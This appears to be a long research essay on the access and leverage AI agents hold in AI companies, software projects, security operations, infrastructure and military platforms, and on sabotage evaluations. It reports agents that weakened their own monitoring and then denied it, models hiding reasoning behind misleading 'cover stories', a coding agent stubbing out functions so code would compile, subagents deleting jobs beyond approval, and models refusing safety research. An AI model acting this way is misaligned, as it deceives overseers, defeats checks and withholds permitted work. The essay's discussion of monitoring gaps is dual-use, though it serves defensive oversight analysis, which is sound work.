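The inoperability model counts only lost function, which is its most serious gap for judging misaligned agents. Orion's customers lost secrets and control over who could enter their networks, but their systems continued to run, so *q* would have been close to zero for all of them. It would also be close to zero if an agent leaked confidential data or made research results slightly wrong.

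In the basic model, losses are also proportional, so a shock twice as large does twice as much damage everywhere. But a hospital might cope easily with a short loss of its records system and then run into serious trouble once staff fall behind. The figures in *A* may also change during the emergency, because staff can weaken the dependency by switching suppliers, postponing less urgent work or going back to paper. But Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their computers and that medical errors become more likely when they do.

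Dynamic models usually represent repair as a rate that the researchers choose in advance. That is reasonable for a storm, which does not react to repairs, but someone who causes a failure deliberately may try to prolong it. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital to work without its normal systems, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average, far longer than most hospital outages after the CrowdStrike update. The comparison is rough because the average covers only attacks serious enough to force a hospital into emergency procedures, but attackers' resistance to recovery could plausibly explain part of the difference.

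The models also leave out the choice of timing. They take the initial shock *c* as given, but a misaligned agent might wait until its actions would do more harm or attract less attention. Stergiopoulos and colleagues describe escalating failures, in which one disruption makes a separate one worse or delays recovery from it. Accidents coincide in this way only by chance, but an agent could deliberately act during another emergency. It could also choose its targets, as the intruders did when they hacked fewer than 100 of the 18,000 customers who had received SolarWinds' updates. Records of accidental outages probably understate what a misaligned agent could do from the same position, particularly if it could affect both the failure and the repair.

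## The access agents have inside AI companies

An AI company supplies its models to many other organizations, so an agent that helps build the next model could eventually affect all of them. AI companies can also give agents work that other organizations can't, because only their own staff can use some of the strongest models. Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published accounts.

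### What the agents do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly coding at the company changed. People wrote the code for the first Claude models. Between 2023 and 2025, they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code to copy into their text editors. Coding agents then began writing and editing code on their own, sometimes whole files at a time. By August 2026, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.

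Axios reported that Anthropic also uses Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 heavily to generate data. Developers can train later models on such data. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline (a series of automated processing steps), then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use.

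OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. In January 2026 the agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also giving researchers much more technical help and monitoring more experiments, though high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI treats this as removing a bottleneck. It may also have removed an informal check, because a colleague who helps with a failed experiment sees how it was set up.

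Some of OpenAI's agents have broad reach. ZenML's *Building a production data agent for 90000 tables at scale* describes an internal agent that finds and combines company data to answer employees' questions, including for critical daily work. Such an agent only needs to read data, but a wrong answer could mislead everyone who relies on it. OpenAI also used its coding agent, Codex, to help move 600 petabytes of data between cloud services in two months, and to release fixes for open-source software without human involvement.

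### Where people still check the work

In November, OpenAI published new measurements of its agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, the agents completed without anyone intervening an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

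Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users).

These figures suggest where people still have to look at the work. In October, 54% of the shorter tasks and 65% of the longer ones failed or needed human help. Over the six months before OpenAI's September account, more than half of even the successful longer tasks involved at least one intervention. But a researcher who intervenes is usually trying to get the code working rather than checking whether the agent has done something harmful.

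Checking an agent's work is more optional on tasks where agents usually succeed. Researchers have good reason to inspect code for serving models, because three-quarters of attempts fail without help. They have less reason to recheck an agent's monitoring of a training run, which it gets right about four times in five. Yet a missed warning may produce no obvious failure, whereas broken code often stops working. The low success rate for serving code also gives some protection to everyone who uses the finished model, but that protection will shrink as agents improve.

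Agents do so much work that thorough review is difficult. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day reviewing would have about 84 minutes for each eight hours of agent activity. Some of that activity may need no review, but the researcher would also have no time for anything else. EconoTimes reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, while researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The heaviest users probably have the most output to check and the least time for each piece.

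People still contribute much of the judgement. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". According to The Rundown AI, researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". When the researchers discussed the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Agents had therefore begun to influence the design of new models as well as the code.

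OpenAI's success rates are a poor guide to whether the agents are aligned, because an agent that finished its task and also did something harmful could count as a success. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March may not reflect ability alone. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. A person might also have found it hard to tell what the agent had done in some of those sessions.

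### Research automation and the next model

Most of the positions in this comparison let an agent affect systems that already exist. Research automation also lets it affect later AI models, including models that will do research themselves. A flaw that an agent introduced into training data or an experiment could pass to the next model and then reach the company's customers. Developers who find the flaw only after training may have to retrain the model or withdraw it.

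AI assistance may already be speeding up AI development. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimates Anthropic's scores on benchmarks with well-specified tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, and the result may not apply to research with less clear goals. Faster development would leave people less time to find a flaw before it reached the next model.

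AI companies report several checks on this work. Anthropic's February risk report lists monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and automated "offline" monitoring, which examines coding agents' activity after the fact. It also covers the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start to use a model internally.

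After-the-fact monitoring helps most if developers find a problem before the next model depends on the agent's work. Limits on access to weights help prevent self-exfiltration but do little to stop an agent from making research results slightly wrong, which doesn't require stealing anything.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI aspires to develop these documents into safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The documents could make developers examine a run before continuing it, but their value would depend partly on whether agents had produced the evidence.

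Companies do not always have people review the code that agents write. ZenML's *Extreme Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a five-month experiment at OpenAI in which agents wrote more than one million lines of code for an internal test product. The team stopped reviewing and merging the code by hand and left both steps to agents. Because this was an internal product, the experiment is weak evidence of how OpenAI reviews the code that trains its models.

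Restrictions on one model can also move work to others. In August, OpenAI confined Astra to higher-security research environments because of early evidence that it had critical cyber capabilities. The following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the decline. The restriction reduced what Astra could reach, but the other models' additional training and experiments needed their own checks.

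### Agents that monitor other agents

People cannot read everything that thousands of agents do, so companies use AI for some of the monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which AI models and an investigating agent review the activity of other agents before people respond.

A monitoring agent that fails to flag suspicious behaviour weakens a safeguard for every agent it monitors. Yet it may need only to read records and raise flags, so its permissions could look about as harmless as those of an agent that summarizes support tickets. Suppose ten agents could each do 100 units of harm, and monitoring prevents 80% of it. If all ten misbehaved, 200 units of harm would get through with monitoring and 1,000 without it. The monitor's failure would therefore add 800 units, eight times what any one of the agents could do alone.

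A monitor that misses misbehavior does harm only if other agents misbehave, whereas a research agent can ruin an experiment on its own. This is a reason to rank monitoring lower, but a much weaker one when the monitor and the other agents are copies of the same model and share its flaws.

A company can measure part of this risk by testing the monitor on cases the company already knows the answer to. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal activity. Tests on past incidents are most useful against behaviour someone has already recognized, and are weaker evidence about new kinds of misconduct. Audits can also find new kinds, but only if the auditors recognize what the monitor missed.

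A coding agent can have some of a monitor's leverage if it can change the monitoring software. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reports. One of the agents later denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A company that wants to know which agents could disable its safeguards therefore has to check which ones can edit the monitoring software, as well as which ones do the monitoring.

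Agents also help to assess models and the risks they pose. Before Anthropic published its August risk report, it gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and Slack channels. It then asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or excessively redacted what the company knew, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The review took 24 minutes and began with an acknowledgement that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's own assessment.

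Mythos 5 had access to much more of the underlying evidence than METR's reviewers of the misalignment section, which could help it find omissions that outsiders would miss. But it was one of the main models under assessment, so it had a conflict of interest, which disclosure did not remove. The reviewing role would give a misaligned model little leverage if staff treated the review as one opinion among several and checked its findings, but far more if they relied on a favourable review to decide how much access to give the next model.

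### Unmonitored agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's August report also describes a case, recounted in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic's logging and automated offline monitoring did not cover this employee's use of AI. Outdated instructions led the main agent to start several subagents that could act without the usual requests for permission. An agent then deleted computing jobs.

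Logs and offline monitoring could not have revealed the problem, so people must have found it another way, such as by noticing the missing jobs. Deleted jobs are fairly easy to spot, but if the subagents had copied confidential data or made a small change to an experiment, people might have taken much longer to notice, or never noticed.

The deletion does not show that the agents were misaligned, since they may have made an honest mistake while following bad instructions. Their leverage was high either way, because they had sensitive access and were allowed to act without routine checks. A job title such as "coding assistant" would not have revealed this. The case also resembles the forgotten access in CERT's studies of human insiders, in which an organization's official record of permissions did not match what people could actually do.

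A company could address this combination directly by refusing access to sensitive systems from any account that its monitoring doesn't cover, and by preventing agents from giving their subagents more freedom than a person has approved. The limit on subagents is important even when monitoring works, because after-the-fact monitoring may not detect a deletion until the damage is done.

Gaps in monitoring extended beyond one employee. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents at Anthropic that contributed to its higher risk rating happened in an area where monitoring sampled well under 1% of activity. This weakens the company's argument that monitoring would catch at least one of a misaligned model's many attempts, because that argument holds only where the company monitors well.

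### Should the strongest models stay inside?

Some people at AI companies think developers should stop releasing their strongest models to the public. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with this debate for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders believed the companies could solve the problem, while others thought they should stop training new models entirely.

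One proposal is to keep frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders access to their abilities only through products for specific fields, such as science and mathematics. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse the models. It would also keep the models out of positions in governments and other companies, where the developer may know little about how people use and monitor them. If a problem appeared, the developer could withdraw a model without coordinating with thousands of customers.

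Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of one recent model to allow more security work, and said it might slow down or hold back even when costly. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

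AI companies use models internally to automate research and monitor other agents, two of the positions where a misaligned model could do the most lasting harm. A rogue internal deployment would also begin with internal use. Keeping a model internal therefore leaves some of the positions with the most leverage in place, although it removes many with less. The harm may also reach beyond the company, as Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face.

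The proposal also depends on monitoring, which may be getting harder. Developers have often looked for dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These are anonymous accounts of models that outsiders cannot examine, so it is hard to know how common the behaviour is. If the accounts are accurate, companies may be least able to monitor the models they keep internal.

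Not training a model would avoid all of these positions, but the company would also lose the model's help with safety research. A less drastic choice is to train the model and restrict its internal work. For example, a company might use it to solve mathematical problems in an isolated environment while keeping it away from training data, model weights and monitoring systems. Such restrictions affect the model's leverage more directly than the decision about whether to release it, but the public debate about release leaves them out.

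### What the companies' accounts cannot establish

The published figures mainly measure agents' activity, such as how much they cost, how long they run and how many tasks they finish. These figures are a poor guide to access, because an agent that spends a week testing ideas in a sandbox may have much less leverage than one that spends five minutes changing a monitoring system. OpenAI also notes that its usage measures cover most, but not all, of its coding agents' work. If the unmeasured work includes the use of unusual tools or accounts, it may include some of the positions that most need attention.

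The figures from different companies are hard to compare, and they don't show which company gives its agents more power. Anthropic's 26% is the share of research and development that Claude led under supervision, weighted by how long the work would have taken people. OpenAI's 46% is the share of delegated tasks of a certain length that agents completed without intervention. Anthropic's index also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so a misaligned model could distort the evidence of how much work it does.

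Anthropic and OpenAI can disclose only the failures they have found, so if they report none in a deployment position, that is weak evidence that none occurred there. Other developers may give agents broader access or check them less carefully.

A member of OpenAI's team pointed out that, by default, only a few frontier AI companies will see how much AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to track this progress publicly. This would be more useful for comparing deployment positions if companies also had to disclose what share of agents' work on sensitive systems they monitor and which agents can change the monitoring.

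## The access agents have in other organizations

Outside AI companies, some of the most detailed public evidence about agents' work comes from software development, because many projects publish their code and the history of changes to it. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest platform for this. Programmers and agents propose changes there by opening pull requests. Other people can comment on a pull request or approve it, and someone then merges it, which adds the change to the project.

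### Agents that write and review code

In September 2026, AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, up from 17% in March (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026, citing GitHub's *Octoverse*, 2026). Agents started 110 million pull requests that month, about six times as many as in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true number is probably higher (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). These figures cover only first drafts, so they don't show how much of the code agents wrote or how much people changed the drafts.

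Agents also review code. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot, its AI coding product, does more than one in five code reviews on the platform. More than 12,000 organizations run it automatically on every pull request. Copilot can read the proposed change, the rest of the project's code and any linked discussions. It comments on problems and suggests fixes, which developers can apply in batches. GitHub describes this as a first pass before people decide what to merge.

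A review agent can also influence a project by not commenting. Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews because GitHub prefers silence to unhelpful comments. A developer can't tell from the silence whether the change has no serious problems or the agent missed one. If developers treat silence as approval, an agent that can't change code still affects which changes they review closely.

AI reviewers have not clearly improved code reviews. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects, from before the projects used generative AI to after they adopted review agents. Teams reached decisions faster when agents started the review or several agents took part, but review quality did not improve. The projects may have changed in other ways during that time, so the comparison can't establish what the agents caused, but it gives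 no reason to think that agents make up for a loss of human attention.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that agents started more than half of the review conversations in 300 projects, nearly all of them about code that people had written. People reviewed agents' code in only 2.3% of the conversations. The study included only projects that already used AI reviewers heavily, so they are not typical.

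It is harder to establish how often people check agents' changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had some human involvement. The 84% without recorded human involvement is an upper limit on the share that no person checked, since someone may read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

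Review of agents' changes looks better in other samples. In five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied, 89% of agents' pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, compared with 95% of people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects reviewed agents' changes less often than people's, but that the gap was narrowing.

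Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers calculate the averages. Suppose one large project leaves 900 of its 1,000 agent changes unreviewed, while nine small projects each review all ten of theirs. About 83% of all changes are then unreviewed, but the average project leaves only 9% unreviewed. *3100 Opinions* averages within each project first, so the largest projects don't dominate the result. This describes a typical project better, but the percentage of all changes is closer to the amount of unchecked code.

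Projects also seem to choose which of the agents' changes to review. Among projects that merged some changes without review, *3100 Opinions* found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Skipping review of the changes that look least risky is a sensible way to save time, but tests check other code, so a faulty test can let faults in that code go unnoticed.

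Agents' pull requests also give reviewers more to look at. According to Rojas, 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests.

### Who can merge a change

Agents' pull requests go through the same process as everyone else's, as Rojas points out, but that process doesn't always require a review. Whether a change gets merged depends largely on who has permission to merge. In the five projects in *Merged, Not Measured*, teams merged 80% of people's pull requests and 41% of agents'. When someone other than the author had approved the change, the rates were 96% and 95%. Without that approval, 61% of people's changes were still merged, usually by the people who wrote them, compared with 12% of agents' changes.

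The clearest example is Airbyte, a project for moving data between systems. Of the 162 human pull requests, 152 were merged, although other people had approved only 17 of the 162. The human authors merged 136 without approval. Of the agents' 169 pull requests, 72 were approved and 63 of those were merged, compared with 8 of the 97 that were not approved. Airbyte therefore checked agents more strictly than people, and doing so required no special theory of AI risk. Human authors could merge their own changes, while agents, in practice, had to wait for someone else.

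An agent that works through a person's account may escape this check. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where agents used the lead developer's account to open nearly all of the developer's pull requests. Agents also issued commands to approve and merge changes. The study found these commands by searching transcripts of the agents' work, and a manual check of a sample of 30 confirmed 29. The transcripts show only that an agent issued a command. The developer might have decided on that particular approval, or given a general instruction hours earlier and never looked at the change. GitHub would show either as the account owner's approval.

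Approvals under an agent's own name seem to be rare. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found them on 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of the merged ones it studied. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change before the software merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review, though a person may have set up a rule to merge anything that passed the automated tests. The number is low partly because most coding agents do not have permission to merge by default. This is reassuring about agents with their own accounts, but the count would not include agents like those at the startup.

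The same study identifies a more basic gap in the public data. Projects can set branch protection rules, which determine who may change the main version of the code and whose approval they need, but public histories don't include these rules. A researcher can see that nobody merged a change without approval last month, but not whether the rules would have allowed anyone to do so.

Data on how carefully people review agents' work are also incomplete. In September 2026, GitHub began giving organizations figures on how long pull requests spend at each stage of review (GitHub, *Usage metrics API adds pull request review stages*, 2026). At first the figures covered only pull requests with a human author and a human reviewer, so a company could not use them to check whether its staff spent less time reviewing agents' changes than people's.

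Where people keep control, they turn down or abandon many of the agents' proposals. Microsoft used Copilot's coding agent for ten months on the core of .NET, a platform for building and running software. The agent opened 878 pull requests, and the team merged 535, or 61%. Some of the rest may have failed for reasons unrelated to quality, but the merge rate suggests that the team was not approving changes automatically. Strict review is especially valuable here because a fault in .NET could affect software at many other organizations.

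### How much code one person can supervise

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rejects many memory errors before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate the 535,496 lines by hand. With up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, the job took 11 days.

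The change added 1,009,272 lines. A person would have had to read about 64 lines a minute, without sleeping, to read them all in 11 days. Sumner supervised the process instead. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, to make them less inclined to accept the change.

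Sumner read the agents' output for signs of trouble and changed their instructions when a problem recurred. When Claude was trying to get the code to compile (convert into a form a computer can run), it began replacing functions that caused errors with placeholders. This let the code compile but didn't produce a working program. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

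The most independent check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks. Sumner waited until every test passed on the builds for all six platforms, confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands and then merged the code personally. Copies of Claude might all overlook the same fault, but a test gives the same result whoever wrote the code. However, the suite covers only behaviour that someone thought to test.

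Many people were soon relying on the new code, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun, and versions released from 17 June onward use the translated program. Willison (2026) examined an installed copy of Claude Code in July and found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release. Sumner says that "barely anyone noticed" the change. The uneventful switch is good evidence that the translation worked, but it also means that users had little opportunity to notice less obvious problems. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and so has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

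GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot agent software was slower and more gradual. The software runs agents' sessions, tools and calls to AI models, and products such as the code editors VS Code and Visual Studio depend on it. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). Over about 14.5 weeks, agents wrote most of the new code, which came to more than 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review.

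*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by Toub's account, the AI cost about $120,000 and the work took roughly three weeks of Toub's own time. Even if Toub had done nothing but read for three 40-hour weeks, getting through 800,000 lines would have meant reading nearly 6,700 lines an hour. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that teammates also reviewed the work, but no human read all of it.

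The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way. If a release caused a problem, the team had only a few recent changes to investigate, whereas Bun's whole translation arrived in a single merge.

Both projects were also unusually easy to check, because the old program defined what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex notes that new software has no existing program to check against, and that even in a rewrite agents can miss undocumented behaviour of the old system. One person probably could not supervise the same amount of new software as well. The two rewrites gave agents influence over other agents, since the finished programs run Claude Code and Copilot. A flaw in either program could affect later agents' work, as could a flaw in research code at an AI company.

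### Sorting security alerts

Security software raises an alert when it detects something unusual on a network, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. Many alerts are harmless, so an analyst triages them by gathering information about each one, dismissing the false alarms and passing the rest on for investigation. An agent can help with all of this, but its leverage depends on which decisions it can carry out without a person.

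| What the agent may do | If it misses a real intrusion | If it mistakes harmless activity for an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rank alerts | Analysts reach the alert late, or never | Analysts waste time |
| Close alerts | Nobody investigates, unless someone rechecks closed alerts | The alert stays open and analysts waste time |
| Isolate machines | The intruder stays connected | People lose access to a working computer |

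An agent that only ranks alerts is much safer than one that can close them, as long as people eventually reach the bottom of the list. If an organization receives 1,000 alerts a day and its analysts can investigate 100, they will never see the 900 that the agent ranks lowest, so the agent has in effect closed them. If the analysts also checked 50 of those 900 at random, they would have about a 6% chance of seeing any particular one. What the agent can do in practice therefore depends on how many people work with it as well as on its settings.

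Isolating a machine means cutting it off from the network so that an intruder can't use it to reach others. Organizations have a good reason to let software do this without waiting for approval, because speed matters. The same permission would let a misaligned agent disconnect a hospital's records system or a company's payment system. But people would notice almost immediately, and they could reconnect the machines quickly if they had a way to do it without the agent. A wrongly closed alert could let an intrusion go unnoticed for months, as the SolarWinds intrusion did. Closing alerts can therefore give an agent more leverage than isolating machines, even though it seems like a smaller permission.

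Organizations can limit the two permissions differently. An agent might be allowed to isolate an employee's laptop without asking but need approval to isolate a server that many others depend on. For closed alerts, it is better to keep the original records where the agent can't alter them and have someone else recheck a sample.

A security agent can also be dangerous because of what it knows. To judge an alert, it may need to know how an organization defends itself and where those defences are weak. Pistillo and colleagues count this "special understanding" as a form of access. They warn that AI models may gain such an understanding of the defences of federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure. Withdrawing the agent's permissions would not undo a leak of this knowledge.

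### Running cloud systems and physical plant

Cloud operations agents help keep online services running. An agent may read logs to find the cause of a fault, recommend a repair, or restart a service and change its settings directly. The agent's work affects everyone who uses the service. OpenAI, for example, has used its coding agent to help move data between cloud services.

Many organizations now manage these systems through infrastructure as code, in which files describe the servers, networks and access rules they want. Software reads the files and sets up the systems to match. Infrastructure changes then go through pull requests, like changes to other code. Where the software applies merged files automatically, anyone with permission to merge a change can alter the running system.

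*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared 199,343 human infrastructure-as-code pull requests with 27,842 from "silent" agents, whose involvement was not disclosed. The median silent-agent pull request changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for the median human one. Projects merged 87.4% of the silent agents' pull requests and 78.9% of the human ones.

Silent agents' overall merge rate was higher than people's because these agents did more of their work in projects that accepted most changes from anyone. Within the same project, their pull requests were about 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's, so the higher overall rate doesn't mean that reviewers preferred the agents' work. The merge rates also don't show how carefully people examined the files or whether the changes later caused trouble.

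Infrastructure as code makes some mistakes easy to undo, because a team can go back to an earlier version of the files. But restoring the settings does not restore deleted data or recover secrets that leaked while an access rule was too loose.

An agent's actions are even harder to reverse in operational technology, the computers and control systems that run physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and railway signals. An operator can reset a control in seconds, but that won't repair a broken turbine. An agent that reads sensor data and recommends maintenance has to persuade an operator before anything happens, while one that adjusts the equipment directly can act without approval. This difference matters less if operators have no other source of information, since they may act on whatever the agent reports.

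Industrial equipment can also have physical safeguards that most software lacks. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, even if an agent has full control of the software. Such devices protect against particular dangers, like overpressure, but do little to prevent a long shutdown. Operators who can run the equipment by hand are a broader safeguard if they stay in practice.

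The Australian Signals Directorate recommends agents for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Directly controlling a power station clearly would not qualify, while drafting its maintenance schedules might. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as an agent that manages the cloud service a plant's operators rely on for their data but has no permissions that refer to physical equipment.

### Stopping an agent mid-task

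In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had proposed that companies treat advanced AI models as insider risks. Nadella compared the models to powerful insiders who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He said an authorized person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

The Bun rewrite shows why this is useful. About two minutes after the agents began translating all the files, they started to interfere with each other's unfinished work. Sumner, who was watching, had the instructions changed and then let the work resume. If nobody had looked until the end, the agents could have wasted hours or lost much of the code.

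Stopping an agent comes too late if a single action can do the harm. Someone also has to notice the problem before they can stop the agent, which is difficult when the agent's mistake is leaving an alert closed.

Stopping an agent partway through infrastructure work can cause its own problems. If the agent has moved only half of a database, the service may be unusable, and staff need to know how to finish the move or reverse it. Whoever stops the agent must also be able to do so without going through a system it controls. San Francisco had no such option when Terry Childs locked the city out of its network.

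### Government and military support

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, gives its personnel access to AI through a platform called GenAI.mil. The platform has reached more than 1.3 million users, according to Pistillo and colleagues. It is the Marine Corps' standard AI platform and the Department of the Navy's standard service for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

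Personnel can create their own agents on GenAI.mil. The department assigns cloud systems an impact level based on how sensitive the information they may hold is, and it has authorized these agents to work at Level 5, which covers its most sensitive unclassified data. AI models also run on the department's classified networks, at Levels 6 and 7.

The number of users is a poor guide to the number of agents, because many people may only ask a chatbot questions. But even if only one user in a hundred created an agent, there would be 13,000 agents, each doing a job that an employee chose. Supervising that many would be difficult without a central list of what each agent does and who is responsible for it.

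An impact level also doesn't specify what an agent may do with the data. An agent that summarizes maintenance records and one that changes them or sends orders to suppliers could both operate at Level 5. The first would mainly endanger the confidentiality of the records, while the second could also affect whether equipment was ready when soldiers needed it.

Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that the department and national security agencies use AI for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Much of the output is advice that officials can reject, but they may have trouble judging it if they lack the time or information to repeat the analysis.

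The most serious reported use is in live military operations, where systems that include AI identify and prioritize targets in real time. A system that prioritizes targets has some of the same influence as an agent that ranks security alerts, because it affects what people consider first and what they never consider. A mistake here can kill people. A person's approval of each strike is an independent check only if that person has enough time and some evidence from outside the system. The press reports that Pistillo and colleagues cite are about AI systems in general, so they do not prove that agents choose targets on their own.

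The department's data have also reportedly been used for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. This could make access harder to withdraw, because administrators can quickly disconnect an agent from a database, but a model may retain some of what it learned in training. Anyone who later gives that model a different job would need to know what data it was trained on.

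Agencies already monitor what people do on classified networks, and the same monitoring might record much of what agents do there. Its usefulness would depend on whether the records distinguished an agent's actions from those of the person it worked for. If both appeared under the same name, investigators would face the same problem as at the financial technology startup, where an approval from a human account did not show that a human had made the decision.

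Pistillo and colleagues report the number of users and the sensitivity of the data and networks, but not how many agents may act without approval, which matters more for leverage. The government has good reason to keep the permissions of individual agents secret, since an adversary could use that information to choose a target. It could still publish how many agents may only read, how many may propose changes, and how many may apply changes without approval. Companies that use agents for code review, security or infrastructure could publish the same three numbers without revealing how any particular system works.

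## What controlled experiments on sabotage found

Researchers can't tell from a list of permissions whether an agent would misuse them, or whether anyone would catch it if it did, so they give AI models simulated jobs that offer a chance to do harm. Several of the studies use Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the people and computer systems around the model under test.

### Research agents inside an AI company

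The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research if a frontier AI company used them as research agents. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an early round of these tests on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The model's task in each scenario was to help monitor or change an AI model's behaviour, sometimes its own. An AI grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of the flagged runs and judged every run in that sample a false alarm.

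Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research meant to make models less autonomous. Refusals slow research, but they are much less dangerous than sabotage because researchers know about them.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* later expanded the test to 297 scenarios. The Claude models Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 worked through whole tasks without human intervention. None of the four started to sabotage the research, and the two newest almost never refused to help.

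Even a test with 297 scenarios can't rule out a low rate of sabotage. A model that sabotaged one task in 1,000 would have about a 74% chance of going through all 297 once without sabotaging any. In a job with 100,000 tasks, the same model would sabotage about 100.

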